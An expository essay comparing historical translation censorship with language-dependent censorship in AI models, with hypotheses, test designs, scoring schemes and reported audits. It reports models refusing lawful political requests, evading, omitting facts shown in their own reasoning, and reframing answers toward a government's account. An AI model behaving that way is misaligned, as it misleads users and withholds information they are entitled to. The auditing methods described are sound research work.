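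Between 1834 and 1841 the committee banned about 4 percent of the new Italian titles it examined, compared with 13 percent of the French ones. This fits the idea that censors worried less about languages few people could read, though the Italian books may also have been tamer. When Italian publishers issued pamphlets about the revolutions of 1848 and 1849, the committee banned 28 Italian publications in a single year.

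In the 1830s and 1840s, Russian bookshops freely sold Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed* in Italian and French. But in 1834 a St Petersburg censor, Gaevsky, refused to approve the second part of a Russian translation, saying the novel would do more harm than good. The book includes a bread riot and a plague in seventeenth-century Milan, and Russia had just been through a cholera epidemic with riots, as well as an uprising in Poland. A Russian version of the whole novel came out only in 1854, with cuts.

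In 1835 Gaevsky received the whole novel in Polish. After reading it all, he admitted that the riot was less important than he had thought. Still, he wrote that even if the riot chapters proved acceptable in Russian, "one can hardly allow them in a Polish translation". The censorship committee removed two chapters, and only the first volume ever appeared.

The Portuguese reasoning about readers could explain why the Italian edition was censored less strictly than the Russian one, but it can't explain why Polish was censored more strictly than Russian, since far fewer people in the empire read Polish. The difference was political, as it had been with Catalan, and Gaevsky said so openly. In 1842 he found nothing wrong with a play by Carlo Goldoni but recommended cutting or softening passages on sixteen pages "only because this is a translation into Polish".

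Dante's *Inferno* seems to repeat the pattern. In 1852 a St Petersburg censor rejected a Polish translation as "untimely", while a Russian translation reviewed at about the same time passed with twenty tercets cut. But the Polish translator had been in political exile, and contemporaries said that the censor could not read Polish. Either fact might have affected the outcome, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Gaevsky's explanation.

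The argument about small readerships also came up in the foreign committee. In 1855 it examined a French prose translation of Dante by Félicité de Lamennais, a radical priest, whose introduction attacked monarchy and the Church hierarchy. The censor, the poet Apollon Maikov, admired Italian literature and proposed leniency because most people would never read the book, let alone its introduction. The committee allowed the translation but ordered the chapter on Dante's political doctrine removed from copies for the public.

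### Protecting readers, limiting reach or saving effort

A censor might have had any of several motives for allowing a book in French but refusing it in Portuguese. The Chessman report is mainly about protecting certain readers. It describes the book as dangerous for the young and unstable but harmless, even useful, for the educated. On this view, a book's language is a rough indication of who will read it, much as the language of a question might be used in an AI model as a rough indication of the user's country.

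The censors sometimes specified who could read a book instead of relying on its language. In 1961 they banned a book in Spanish on treating impotence, but the final decision exempted doctors, jurists and other educated scholars. In 1962 they approved a Brazilian translation of an American doctor's book on sex in marriage for doctors, lawyers, interested students and "in general, adults". Seruya asks how anyone could have policed what people read in private, which the reports don't explain.

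Limiting reach is a different aim, because it concerns how many people read a book rather than what sort of people they are. In 1955 the censors let bookshops order a French book of essays on Marxism for customers who asked for it but forbade them to put it in the window. This reduced the number of people who would come across the book by chance, but an impressionable student who knew the title could still order it. A small, expensive edition could also limit readership without relying on a foreign language, as it had for Catalan translations of the classics.

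The censors also had too much to read. Pimenta Gonçalves describes a 1933 plan by Álvaro Salvação Barreto, the director of censorship, to rely on bookshops and the police to find the books that needed attention, because his office could not examine every publication. A censor with too much to read may pass a book because stopping it isn't worth the effort, whatever its likely effect on readers. In a 1966 report, a censor called Erskine Caldwell's *Gretta* rather scabrous but recommended leaving it alone, since the Portuguese translation was already in its fourth edition and nobody had complained. Saving effort could also make the office stricter, as when it automatically banned the Brazilian edition of *L'Invitée*.

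These motives would lead to different decisions in other cases. A censor who wanted to protect the uneducated could approve a French bestseller that sold only to university graduates, while one who wanted to limit a book's reach would object to its sales. Both would have had reason to act against *Gretta*, which the overworked censor let through. We usually can't distinguish the motives from a single pair of verdicts on a French book and its translation, and the reasons censors gave in their reports aren't always reliable either. In 1953 a censor reviewing a French translation of a book on the Soviet economy warned that the "illiterate population" was especially likely to absorb its ideas without thinking, although people who could not read Portuguese were unlikely to be able to read a book in French.

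## From the archives to hypotheses about models

A person testing a model can ask the same question hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, such as the language, the topic, the user's stated country or the software around the model. A historian can't go back and ask a Portuguese censor whether he would have allowed a translation of *Kaputt* if only scholars could buy it. Testing a model this way can separate explanations that are hard to tell apart in the censors' files, but only if the tester works out beforehand what each one predicts.

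Liu and colleagues drew their hypothesis from research on Chinese social media, which suggested that the government worries less about criticism than about anything that helps people organise. If developers built the same priorities into their models, Chinese models should tend to refuse to help organise even a lawful rally in support of the government. Avoiding criticism of the government would not by itself explain such refusals. The Chinese models refused these requests more than twice as often as requests for help with supportive writing or research that involved nobody else.

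The table below lists five hypotheses drawn from the translation archives by the same method. It also lists a rival explanation, that the language gap is unrelated to how sensitive a topic is.

| Explanation | Historical pattern | Possible cause in a model | What a test should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited text | Bans on Catalan translations limited what people could read in Catalan | Pretraining text in the language leans towards an authority's account | Answers lean the same way as the text, even in models whose makers had no political aim | No lean in models that learned from that text, or a lean that appears only after post-training |
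| Added rules | Censors used questionnaires and lists of banned authors, and offices applied them differently | Post-training teaches the model to refuse certain topics or use set phrases | Refusals or set phrases on particular topics, with differences between developers in the same language | The same gap in every developer's model, spread evenly over political topics |
| Service filter | Portuguese police and postal clerks intercepted finished books | Software around the model blocks requests or replaces answers | The same model answers when someone runs it elsewhere | The same refusals wherever the model runs |
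| Inferred reader | Portuguese censors allowed a book in French for educated readers but refused a translation | The model treats the language as a clue to the user's country | The gap shrinks once the user states a country | The gap stays the same |
| Thin supervision | Few officials in Moscow could read Estonian | Developers train and check restrictions mainly in English and a few other languages | Less-used languages are looser on all sensitive topics, political or not | Less-used languages are equally strict, or looser only on politics |
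| Rival: weaker skill, translation error or random variation | Translators worked from different source texts, and censors disagreed about the same author | The model handles the language badly, the translated prompt means something else, or answers vary by chance | A similar gap on control topics | A much larger gap on sensitive topics that persists across translations and repeated runs |

### Telling the explanations apart

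Inherited text should affect models from many companies, since the companies collect text from much the same web. The effect should be stronger in languages whose main country has a less free press. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports this pattern for GPT-5.5, an American model, across 38 countries. But people who write in a language may think well of the country where most of its speakers live, even without government pressure. Waight and colleagues tried to separate government influence from writers' own views by comparing the effect of news scripted by the Chinese state with the effects of other Chinese news and ordinary web pages.

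A rule against discussing a topic should produce a sharper boundary than censorship inherited from training text. If a model refuses to discuss one protest but readily describes a similar one, somebody probably trained it to avoid the first, although censors may also have removed material about that protest from the web. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish these causes. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* describes cases in which DeepSeek's R1 model mentioned sensitive facts while reasoning and then left them out of its answer. Missing training text can't explain those omissions, because the facts appeared in the reasoning.

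*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that switching between Chinese and English made much less difference than switching between a Chinese developer's model and a foreign one. If training text were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter a great deal, so this result points towards added rules. It is not conclusive, because a model's English answers also draw on what it learned from Chinese text, and Chinese developers may train on more of it.

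The test for a service filter is simpler, but it requires an open-weight model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that with a closed model, outsiders can't see where the model ends and the filter begins. The wording of a refusal is only a hint. An error message suggests a filter, but a stock paragraph could come from either, since *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's model itself produced template-like answers.

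When a model's answers change with the language of the question, it may be inferring where the user lives or reproducing the institutions that appear most often in text in that language. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about matters such as taxes and labour rights without naming a country. Questions in Chinese more often got answers about China's rules, and questions in English more often got answers about American ones. Either explanation could account for this result, and a tester has to state the country to distinguish them. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses a suitable design, varying the language of the prompt separately from a sentence such as "I am from India".

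Adding "I live in China" to a request might increase refusals because it makes the request seem to be about China. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than the same request about another country. Testers should try several countries, including some with no connection to the topic.

Thin supervision is the only one of the five hypotheses that requires the less-used language to be looser. This is plausible because post-training is still mostly in English, according to *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026). But a looser language can still be slanted. State media make up an unusually large share of the web text in Uyghur, so a model might rarely refuse a question in Uyghur and still answer it with the government's account.

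Testing the rival explanation requires good control topics. Suppose a model's Thai training data contains little about an obscure dissident but a lot about football. The model will do worse on the dissident even if nobody has censored anything. A fairer control would be an equally obscure person of no political interest. Even then, the data might contain little about the dissident because censors removed the information from the web, in which case the weak answer is also an effect of inherited text.

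### One imagined result

Suppose a tester compares a company's chat app in English and in the main language of a country whose government controls the press. The model is open-weight, so the tester can also run it outside the app. They measure the share of answers that refuse, evade or reframe. They ask hundreds of questions, repeat each one and use more than one translation, so chance could explain gaps of two or three percentage points but not larger ones. All the numbers are invented.

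| What the tester asks | English | Local language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions in the app | 10% | 46% | 36 points |
| Control topics, in the app and outside it | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Political questions outside the app | 10% | 34% | 24 points |
| The same questions with "I live in Canada" added | 10% | 32% | 22 points |
| Requests about illegal drugs, outside the app | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
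| Political questions to another developer's model, outside any app | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

The gap on the control topics is 6 points, so weaker skill or translation error could explain about 6 of the 36 points. The remaining 30 points are the difference-in-differences, so these two factors can't explain all 36.

Running the model outside the app reduces the gap from 36 points to 24. If the app uses the same version of the model that the tester downloaded, something in the service adds about 12 points. This is most likely a filter, though hidden instructions or a web search could have the same effect. A service filter can't explain the remaining 24 points.

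Stating that the user lives in Canada changes the gap by only 2 points, which could be chance. This rules out the inferred reader as a major cause, as long as the model picked up the stated location. The tester can check this by asking a tax question in the local language and seeing whether the answer uses Canadian rules.

The thin supervision hypothesis also fails. It predicts that the model will be looser in the local language, but the model is stricter on politics in that language and shows no sign of being looser on drugs, where the gap is the same as on the control topics.

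Inherited text and added rules both remain possible explanations. Outside the app, the first model's gap is 18 points after subtracting the control gap. The other developer's model has a gap of 8 points if its control gap is also 6 points. Inherited text could produce the 8 points that the models share, especially if most of those answers reframe the question in the language of state media. The first model's additional 10 points look more like the result of added rules if they consist of refusals on a short list of topics.

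The extra lean or avoidance might still come from text, if the first developer used more of the country's news in pretraining. The tester could check this with the base model, the version before post-training, if the developer has published it. A base model doesn't answer questions like an assistant, but the tester can measure how likely it is to continue a sentence in the government's favour. If the lean or avoidance already appears in the base model, post-training can't be its only cause.

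### Several causes at once

In the imagined result, the 36 points divide neatly into 6 for the rival, 12 for the service, 8 for inherited text and 10 for added rules, but real causes can overlap. The filter adds 12 points in the local language, yet it could be blocking anywhere from 12 to 46 percent of the questions, because the model would have refused, evaded or reframed some of them anyway. A company that removed the filter might see little change in what users learn.

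Causes can also cancel each other out. If inherited text makes a model reframe more answers in a less-used language, while thin supervision makes it refuse fewer questions, the total share of unsatisfactory answers could be the same as in English. A tester who looked only at the total would conclude that the language made no difference.

Real audits also suggest more than one cause. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can interpret images, seven from China and two from elsewhere. The Chinese models gave answers favouring the Chinese government's account 7.1 percent of the time in English and 18.7 percent in Chinese, compared with 1.6 and 6.4 percent for the other two. The rate was higher in Chinese for both groups, which Chinese developers' rules alone can't explain. The Chinese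 models also had higher rates than the others in each language, which suggests that the developer matters too. The difference between the groups is less certain, because only two models came from outside China and the size of the difference depended heavily on which judge model scored the answers.

Whether the two causes reinforce each other depends on how one measures their effects. In percentage points, the language gap is more than twice as large for the Chinese models (11.6) as for the others (4.8). But Yang and colleagues compare odds (the share of answers that favour the government's account divided by the share that don't). Switching to Chinese multiplies the odds by about 3 for the Chinese models and about 4 for the others. On that scale, the Chinese models start from a higher level but are no more sensitive to language than the others.

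### Why the archives are not evidence about models

The archives show that certain causes produced certain patterns in offices staffed by people, but a similar pattern in a model can have a different cause. An Estonian editor could print Camus partly because officials classified the series as a magazine. This doesn't make it more likely that a particular company neglected to test its model in Estonian. To find out, someone has to test the model or look at the company's records.

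The list of hypotheses is also probably incomplete, because it includes only causes with a parallel in some censorship system. For example, Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state news shifts a model's answers in Japanese, but a researcher would not have thought to test for this from reading censors' files.

An explanation can seem better supported than it is when it fits what a government has done elsewhere. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in English and Chinese, and counted how many answers acknowledged Taiwan's self-government without adopting Beijing's claims. DeepSeek Chat met this standard on five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Two other Chinese models did worse in English by one question. Ko argued that training text should have made the Chinese answers worse, so the reversal suggested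 deliberate tuning for foreign audiences, in line with China's known propaganda efforts abroad. Ko also calls this explanation speculative.

But Ko had written the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan. If the model's answers came from its training text, we would expect them to be more favourable to Taiwan in that script, even if no one had tuned the English ones. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, a separate paper by Ko, found that changing only the script could reverse an NVIDIA model's answer about Taiwan. Of the other three Chinese models, one did slightly better in English and two failed every question in both languages. China's record of propaganda abroad is a good reason to test for deliberate tuning, but we can't infer from it how DeepSeek trained its model.

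## Building and scoring a matched test across languages

To find out what Spain's censors did to an American novel, a historian tries to compare four texts: the English original, the translation the publisher submitted, the censor's report and the printed book. The Spanish archive makes this possible for many titles. *English-Spanish Translations and Censorship in Spain 1962-1969* (Rioja Barrocal, 2010) describes files that contain the publisher's application, a copy of the text (usually the printer's proofs) and one or more reports. In 153 files with corrections, the censors mostly crossed out the passages they objected to. They sometimes bracketed long ones instead, perhaps because it was quicker.

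Comparing the four texts often shows who made a change. If a passage is missing from the submitted translation, the translator or the publisher left it out. If the censor crossed it out in the proofs and it is missing from the printed book, the censor was responsible. The historian can then classify each change as a cut, a softening or a rewrite, and set aside ordinary mistakes.

A person testing a model has less to work with.

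| Historian's text | Closest equivalent for a model | Can a tester get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign original | A list of the facts or steps that a full answer should contain | Yes, by writing it |
| Submitted translation | The model's answer before any service filter | Usually only with an open-weight model |
| Censor's report | The developer's rules and training records | Rarely, apart from published policies and error messages |
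| Printed book | The answer that reaches the user | Yes |

Treating the English answer as the original, without using the list, is unreliable because the English answer may be slanted too. Comparing it with the Chinese answer shows only the difference between them. In *Model Audit*, an online update to Waight and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small language gap on questions about China because its English answers already favoured the Chinese government.

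### Writing the prompts

Testers should choose the topics and write down what they expect to find before they see any answers. They also need a rule for what counts as sensitive. Yang and colleagues, in their study of models that interpret images, classed a picture as sensitive if its subject had a record of censorship or state suppression, as with the photograph of a man facing a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. The less sensitive pictures were political but officially acceptable, like the standard portrait of Mao Zedong. Two people sorted the 200 pictures independently, and 155 ended up in the sensitive group.

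The best template for the prompts is an experiment that Liu and colleagues ran on ten AI models in 2026. Four came from American developers, four came from Chinese developers, and two were small open-weight models. In each request, an ordinary citizen wants help with a lawful and peaceful activity concerning one of 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage. One version of a request might be about a protest in the Chinese cities of Zhengzhou and Qingdao, another about the same protest in Lisbon and Porto, and a third about two fictional towns. The versions differ only in the names of the places and the government. The citizen either supports or opposes the policy, and wants either to organise other people or to write something alone. These combinations give 216 requests.

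In English, the four Chinese developers' models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about foreign democracies and 28.5 percent of those about fictional places. Without the fictional places for comparison, one could argue that the models refused unusually few requests about the democracies rather than unusually many about China.

Requests with the same wording may still not be equivalent. Organising a protest is more dangerous in Zhengzhou than in Lisbon, so a model might refuse to protect the user. The American models also refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies, a difference that is hard to attribute to Chinese regulation.

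Changing the language of a prompt is harder than changing the name of a city, because every word changes. For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues filled in Chinese templates with the same structure as the English ones. Templates keep the requests parallel but can sound stilted. A tester with fewer prompts can have two people translate each one independently. Native speakers who haven't seen the original can then describe the request in each version, how polite it sounds and whether any term favors one side. This last check matters most for the names of events and territories. If English speakers call something a massacre and the usual term in the other language means "incident", the translator has to choose between a literal translation and the usual term.

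Both translations are worth running, because a gap that appears with only one of them is probably caused by the wording. Amayuelas and colleagues ran into this problem with a single set of translated phrases. For Chinese, the tester also has to choose one script and keep to it, since Ko found that changing only the script could reverse an answer.

The tester should also check that the model understands the prompts. Liu and colleagues did this by asking the Chinese developers' models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four correctly classified 95 percent of the requests for solitary criticism of the government as not involving organisation, so confusing criticism with organising can't explain why they refused some of these requests. The fourth, Doubao, refused even to classify most of the requests about organising people in China.

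### Controls, a third language and repeated runs

The control topics should involve the same kind of task as the sensitive ones. If the sensitive prompts are requests for help with a petition, a control question about the capital of France is too easy and will make almost any language gap on the petition look political. Liu and colleagues used community activities as controls, such as a charity book drive for a public library. In both the political and control requests, a citizen wanted either to recruit volunteers or to write a guide alone.

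The Chinese models refused political requests that involved organising people 27 percentage points more often than political requests that involved only writing. In the controls, which involved community activities, the difference was 8 points. About 19 of the 27 points therefore seem to come from the politics rather than from a general reluctance to help organise things.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether one wants to generalise to other topics or to other models. If politics had no effect, a difference of that size would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time when the topics are treated as the sample, and 26 percent of the time when the four models are. The result is therefore reasonable evidence about these four models but weak evidence about Chinese models in general, and adding more prompts wouldn't make it much stronger for Chinese models as a whole.

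A third language helps separate the effect of a particular language from the effect of not being English. Liu and colleagues chose French because it is neither the main language of the training data nor the language of the politics in question. Suppose a model fails on sensitive prompts 20 points more often in Chinese than in English. If French shows the same gap, Chinese government influence is an unlikely explanation. If the failure rate in French is close to the rate in English, Chinese might still just be harder for the model. A better third language might therefore be one with about as much training text as Chinese, such as Japanese. But Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state news also shifted answers in Japanese, so it isn't a perfect choice either.

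Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each prompt needs several runs. The variation depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which makes a test easy to repeat but can hide a refusal that users would see one time in five. Yang and colleagues used 0.7, a typical value for everyday chat, and ran every prompt three times. For a given model, task and language, the rate of reframing typically varied by about one percentage point between runs.

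All the other settings have to be the same in both languages:

- Each prompt starts a new conversation, with no added instructions.
- Web search and any extended reasoning mode are either on in both languages or off in both.
- The tester alternates between the languages within the same few days, because companies update their services without notice.
- An error message that blocks a sensitive prompt counts as a refusal, with a note that it may come from a filter. An empty answer calls for another run.

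### Five kinds of answer

Before scoring, the tester lists what a full answer to each prompt should contain. Each answer then gets one of five scores. The dock strike example in the table is invented.

| Score | What the answer does | Answer to "Why did the dock strike end?" |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Does what the user asked and includes the listed facts | The police arrested the organisers, and the company raised wages. |
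| Omission | Responds to the question but leaves out a listed fact | The company raised wages. |
| Evasion | Neither refuses nor does what the user asked | Strikes have many causes. The port authority's website has more information. |
| Reframing | Adopts the authority's account | The authorities restored order after foreign agents had misled the workers. |
| Refusal | Openly declines | I can't discuss this topic. |

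The scores are categories rather than a ranking from good to bad. A refusal gives users no information, but they know to look elsewhere, while reframing may leave them with a false belief and no reason to check it. An answer can also fit two categories, for instance if it declines to discuss the strike and then praises the police. Yang and colleagues judged refusal, missing or false information, and reframing separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. A tester who wants a single total can record every category that applies and count each failed answer once.

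Omissions are the hardest to score fairly. In most of their trials, Yang and colleagues asked models only to describe a photograph, but they marked the answers against a list that included the political background. About 85 percent of all answers failed, mostly through harmless omission, and the failure rate was nearly the same in Chinese and English. If the list includes more than the prompt asks for, nearly every answer fails and the score is of little use. Answer length is no substitute, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter. The Chinese models' median answer was 661 characters in English and 197 in Chinese, and it is unclear how much of that difference is missing content.

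Historians have had the same trouble interpreting gaps in translations. Some Spanish researchers use computers to align originals and translations segment by segment, which lets them cover far more text than they could by hand. But Meseguer warns that a translator may make up for an omission in a later sentence, so a missing segment can look like censorship when it is a matter of style. A model may likewise mention the arrests at the end of its answer, so scorers should read the whole answer before marking an omission.

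Some changes matter more than others, and some are uncertain. Katrin Pieper, in Translation Matters' *Translation under Dictatorships* (2020), tried to measure how heavily Portuguese censorship had altered two German films of the 1960s. She looked for cut scenes, missing subtitles and subtitles that deliberately changed the meaning. She scored each change from one point, for a change in nuance, to five, for a change to the message of the whole film. Because the files were incomplete, she also separated definite changes from probable ones.

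The marital comedy *Breakfast in Bed* scored 8 and the thriller *The Monster of London City* scored 10 when only definite changes were counted. With probable changes included, the comedy scored 46 and the thriller 12. Which film was more censored therefore depends on whether the probable changes are counted. A tester can give each failure the same two ratings, for impact and certainty, and publish the results with and without the doubtful cases.

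Pieper also had to distinguish manipulation from the shortening that all subtitles need. The thriller's dialogue contains the word "prostitute" five times, and the Portuguese subtitles never translate it. A subtitler might omit the word once to save space, but five omissions suggest a deliberate choice. Repeated runs can similarly help a tester. Chance is a good explanation if one answer in ten omits the arrests, but not if every answer in one language omits them and none in the other does.

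### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 sensitive and 200 control prompts in languages A and B, and counts anything other than a full answer as a failure. The numbers are invented.

| Prompts | Failed in both languages | Failed only in A | Failed only in B | Total in A | Total in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sensitive | 16 | 8 | 52 | 24 (12%) | 68 (34%) | 22 points |
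| 200 control | 3 | 3 | 11 | 6 (3%) | 14 (7%) | 4 points |

The difference-in-differences is 22 minus 4, or 18 points. To see how much of this could be chance, the tester needs the standard error, which measures how far the result would typically move with a different set of similar prompts. Because every prompt appears in both languages, only prompts whose outcomes differ between the languages contribute to the gap.

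For the sensitive prompts, the two counts, 8 and 52, add up to 60. The tester squares the difference between them, divides by the number of prompts (44² ÷ 200, or 9.7) and subtracts the result from 60, which leaves 50.3. The square root of that is 7.1, and dividing by 200 gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The same steps give about 1.8 points for the control prompts. To get the standard error of the difference-in-differences, the tester squares these two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 4 points. The 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the 18-point estimate, from about 10 to 26 points. Zero is well outside this interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

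This calculation uses one answer per prompt and language. If the tester runs each prompt five times, the 2,000 answers in a language are not independent, because the same awkward phrase may cause all five failures. The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each prompt before doing the calculation. In *Model Audit*, accounting for comparisons that shared a prompt made the standard errors about 30 percent larger.

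A more serious problem is that the subtraction assumes a general weakness in language B adds the same number of points to both kinds of prompt. It might multiply the failures instead. The control failures rose from 6 to 14, a factor of 2.3. If the sensitive failures had risen by the same factor, there would have been 56 in language B. There were 68, so only 12 of the 200 prompts, or 6 points, would be left to explain. That factor is very uncertain because there were so few control failures, but the tester can't rule it out from these data. The best solution is to choose harder control prompts, on which the model fails about as often in language A as it does on the sensitive ones. Adding and multiplying then give nearly the same answer.

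Suppose the tester had counted only open refusals, which make up 22 of the 24 sensitive failures in A and 20 of the 68 in B. The refusal rates are 11 and 10 percent, so the tester would conclude that the model treats the two languages alike. The tester would miss the answers that omit, evade or reframe, 2 in A and 48 in B.

### What counting refusals misses

As with the Catalan novels, counting verdicts in the Spanish archive misses what translators and publishers removed before the censors ruled. Rioja Barrocal found that, of 3,581 translated novels with a recorded verdict from 1962 to 1969, the censors authorised 89 percent without changes, marked 8 percent for alteration and rejected only 72, or 2 percent, outright. She found the earlier cuts by comparing translations with their English originals.

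Liu and colleagues found signs of the same thing in models. When they repeated their experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese developers' models, the models evaded 23 percent of political requests, compared with 2 percent in English. The evasive answers sent users to official channels or hedged so heavily that they gave only part of the help. In Chinese, the models openly refused requests about China 18 percentage points more often than requests about foreign democracies. Counting evasive answers as failures too widened that gap to 32 points.

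The direction of this result is plausible, but the 23 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it only sent the user to official channels. The 23 percent are the answers that gave some help, and many of them might be omissions on the five-part scale. The two AI reviewers that scored the answers agreed almost perfectly on refusals but hardly at all on partial help. In one check of 3,436 answers, one reviewer put 383 in the partial category, and the other agreed on only 5 of them. A further review settled such disagreements for the English answers, but the Chinese scores were still preliminary. The Chinese experiment also included no American models and no third language, so some of the evasion could be typical of Chinese answers from any developer, or of answers in any language other than English.

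The image study by Yang and colleagues does part of this, because it tested all nine models in both Chinese and English. The models reframed the subject in 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of answers to English ones. Every model did so more often in Chinese, by between 3 and 26 percentage points. The refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese, at 3.4 percent compared with 4.9 percent in English, so a tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were a little more open in Chinese.

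Most of the reframing substituted a different account of events, as when a model described the tanks in Beijing as part of a military parade. Such answers contain no telltale phrase, so a keyword search found 73 percent of the open refusals but less than 5 percent of the reframing.

Yang and colleagues also used their less sensitive pictures as controls, but to compare developers rather than languages. The Chinese developers' models reframed sensitive pictures 12.5 percentage points more often than the other models did, and the controls 3.2 points more often. The ten-point gap between the languages was calculated from both kinds of picture together. The controls can't account for much of it, because the Chinese developers' models reframed them less than 4 percent of the time and the others almost never did.

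When Yang and colleagues showed the models pictures of 52 people, places and events, the models reframed about 10 percent of the time and hardly ever refused. When given the names instead, they reframed 36.5 percent of the time and refused 25 percent. Perhaps the models had learned the official account from text, and the names prompted them to repeat it. Or they may not have recognised many of the pictures, so they had nothing to reframe. A test that used only pictures would have made these models look much more neutral than they are.

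Refusal counts can also mislead a tester who follows one product over time. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0 to 5.4 and 2.0 percent, then rose to 4.6, so someone who tracked only refusals would have reported that Qwen was answering more openly. Over the same generations, the share of reframed answers rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 percent. The generations also differ in size and design, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

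### Using a model as the judge

The worked example would produce 4,000 answers with five runs of each prompt, and a third language would add 2,000. Few testers can pay people to read that many, so most use a judge model. Yang and colleagues used two judge models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to score all 21,708 answers in their study, and three human experts scored 200 of them as a check.

The experts agreed on refusal 97 percent of the time but on reframing only 65 percent, so there is no perfect standard for scoring a judge. By majority view, the experts classed 41 of the 200 answers as reframed. Claude found 18 of them and wrongly flagged 3 others, while GPT-5.5 found 19 and wrongly flagged 1. The judges were usually right when they reported reframing, but they missed more than half of it, so the study's reframing rates are probably too low.

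Yang and colleagues argue that missed cases do little harm to comparisons. If a judge catches 45 percent of the reframing in both languages, true rates of 30 and 10 percent will appear as 13.5 and 4.5 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 9, but the ratio is still three to one. However, the ratio is preserved only if the judge misses the same share in each language. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent in both, but the judge catches 60 percent of the reframing in one language and 30 percent in the other. The rates will appear as 12 and 6 percent, and the tester will report a difference that doesn't exist.

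A judge is also a multilingual model, so it may have the same weaknesses as the models it scores. If it learned its Chinese partly from state media, an official phrase that stands out in English may look like ordinary Chinese to it. The 41 reframed answers in the expert sample are too few to measure the judges' error rate separately for each language. A tester should have native speakers score at least a couple of hundred answers per language, including many that the judge scored as full answers, because any reframing it missed would be among them.

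Translating the answers before judging removes part of the problem. *Model Audit* used Google Translate to translate the Chinese answers into English and the English ones into Chinese, so a judge could compare each pair in a single language. Six judge models from five companies then chose the answer that reflected more positively on the country, leader or institution, with the two answers in random order. Using several judges makes the result less dependent on one model's biases, though it won't remove a bias they all share.

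Translation can introduce errors. A machine translator might turn a loaded official term into a neutral one, so the judge would never see the reframing. It might also make an answer clumsy, which may affect how favourable the answer sounds. The tester can look for such errors by having each pair judged once in each language. Where the two verdicts differ, a bilingual person can read the original answers.

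Refusals also complicate pairwise comparisons, because a judge will usually rank a refusal below an answer with some content. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about a government, and the model refuses 20 of them in language B and none in language A. On the other 80, the judges find the answer in B more favourable 48 times. If the tester leaves out the refused questions, B is more favourable in 60 percent of the pairs. If the tester keeps them and the refusals all lose, the figure falls to 48 percent and the slant towards the government disappears.

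The original study by Waight and colleagues included refusals, but *Model Audit* drops any question that the model refused in either language. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dropping them is better for measuring how favourable the answers are, but the remaining questions are probably the less sensitive ones. The audit also finds refusals by searching for typical phrases, and the keyword search in the image study missed about a quarter of the refusals there. Testers can deal with both problems by publishing the comparison with and without the refused questions, along with the refusal rate in each language.

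## Differences inherited from training text

In 2019, Spanish readers had more than twenty editions of Ira Levin's novel *Rosemary's Baby*, all missing two long passages that Franco's censors thought glorified Satan. *Franco's invisible legacy* (Cornellà-Detrell, 2019) explains that publishers were still reprinting the censored texts about forty years after censorship ended, often without knowing that anything was missing.

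The only available version of James Baldwin's *Go Tell It on the Mountain* left out its references to birth control, and UNESCO sponsored the publication. New translations have not always restored the missing parts. Some of the cuts to George Orwell's *Burmese Days* and Ian Fleming's *Thunderball* survived even in editions that were supposed to restore the text. Publishers also exported cut editions to Latin America or reprinted them there, so people in countries that Franco never ruled read books cut by his censors.

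One of the editions of *Rosemary's Baby* is an e-book, and a model trained on it would inherit its cuts even if the model's developer had no rule against mentioning Satan. This would hardly matter for a single novel, because the model has probably also learned from English text about the book. It could matter a good deal if a government shaped much of what people wrote about a subject in one language.

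### Scripted news in an open training set

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 *Nature* article by Waight and colleagues, which combines six studies. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research traced to scripts written by the central government. The other contains about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

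They then searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training set that includes about 189 million Chinese web pages. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. To set the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of texts and judged whether one had copied from the other or both from a third. Just above the threshold, one assistant saw copying in 86 percent of the pairs and the other in 95 percent.

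About 3.1 million Chinese pages, or 1.64 percent of the total, matched state-coordinated text. Among pages that mentioned certain leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. State-coordinated text therefore makes up a much larger share of the Chinese training data about China's politics than of the Chinese training data as a whole.

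Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. Most shared some passages with an article rather than reprinting all of it. A developer who excluded the websites of state newspapers would therefore miss most of this text, much as a Latin American publisher could reprint a censored novel without dealing with a censor.

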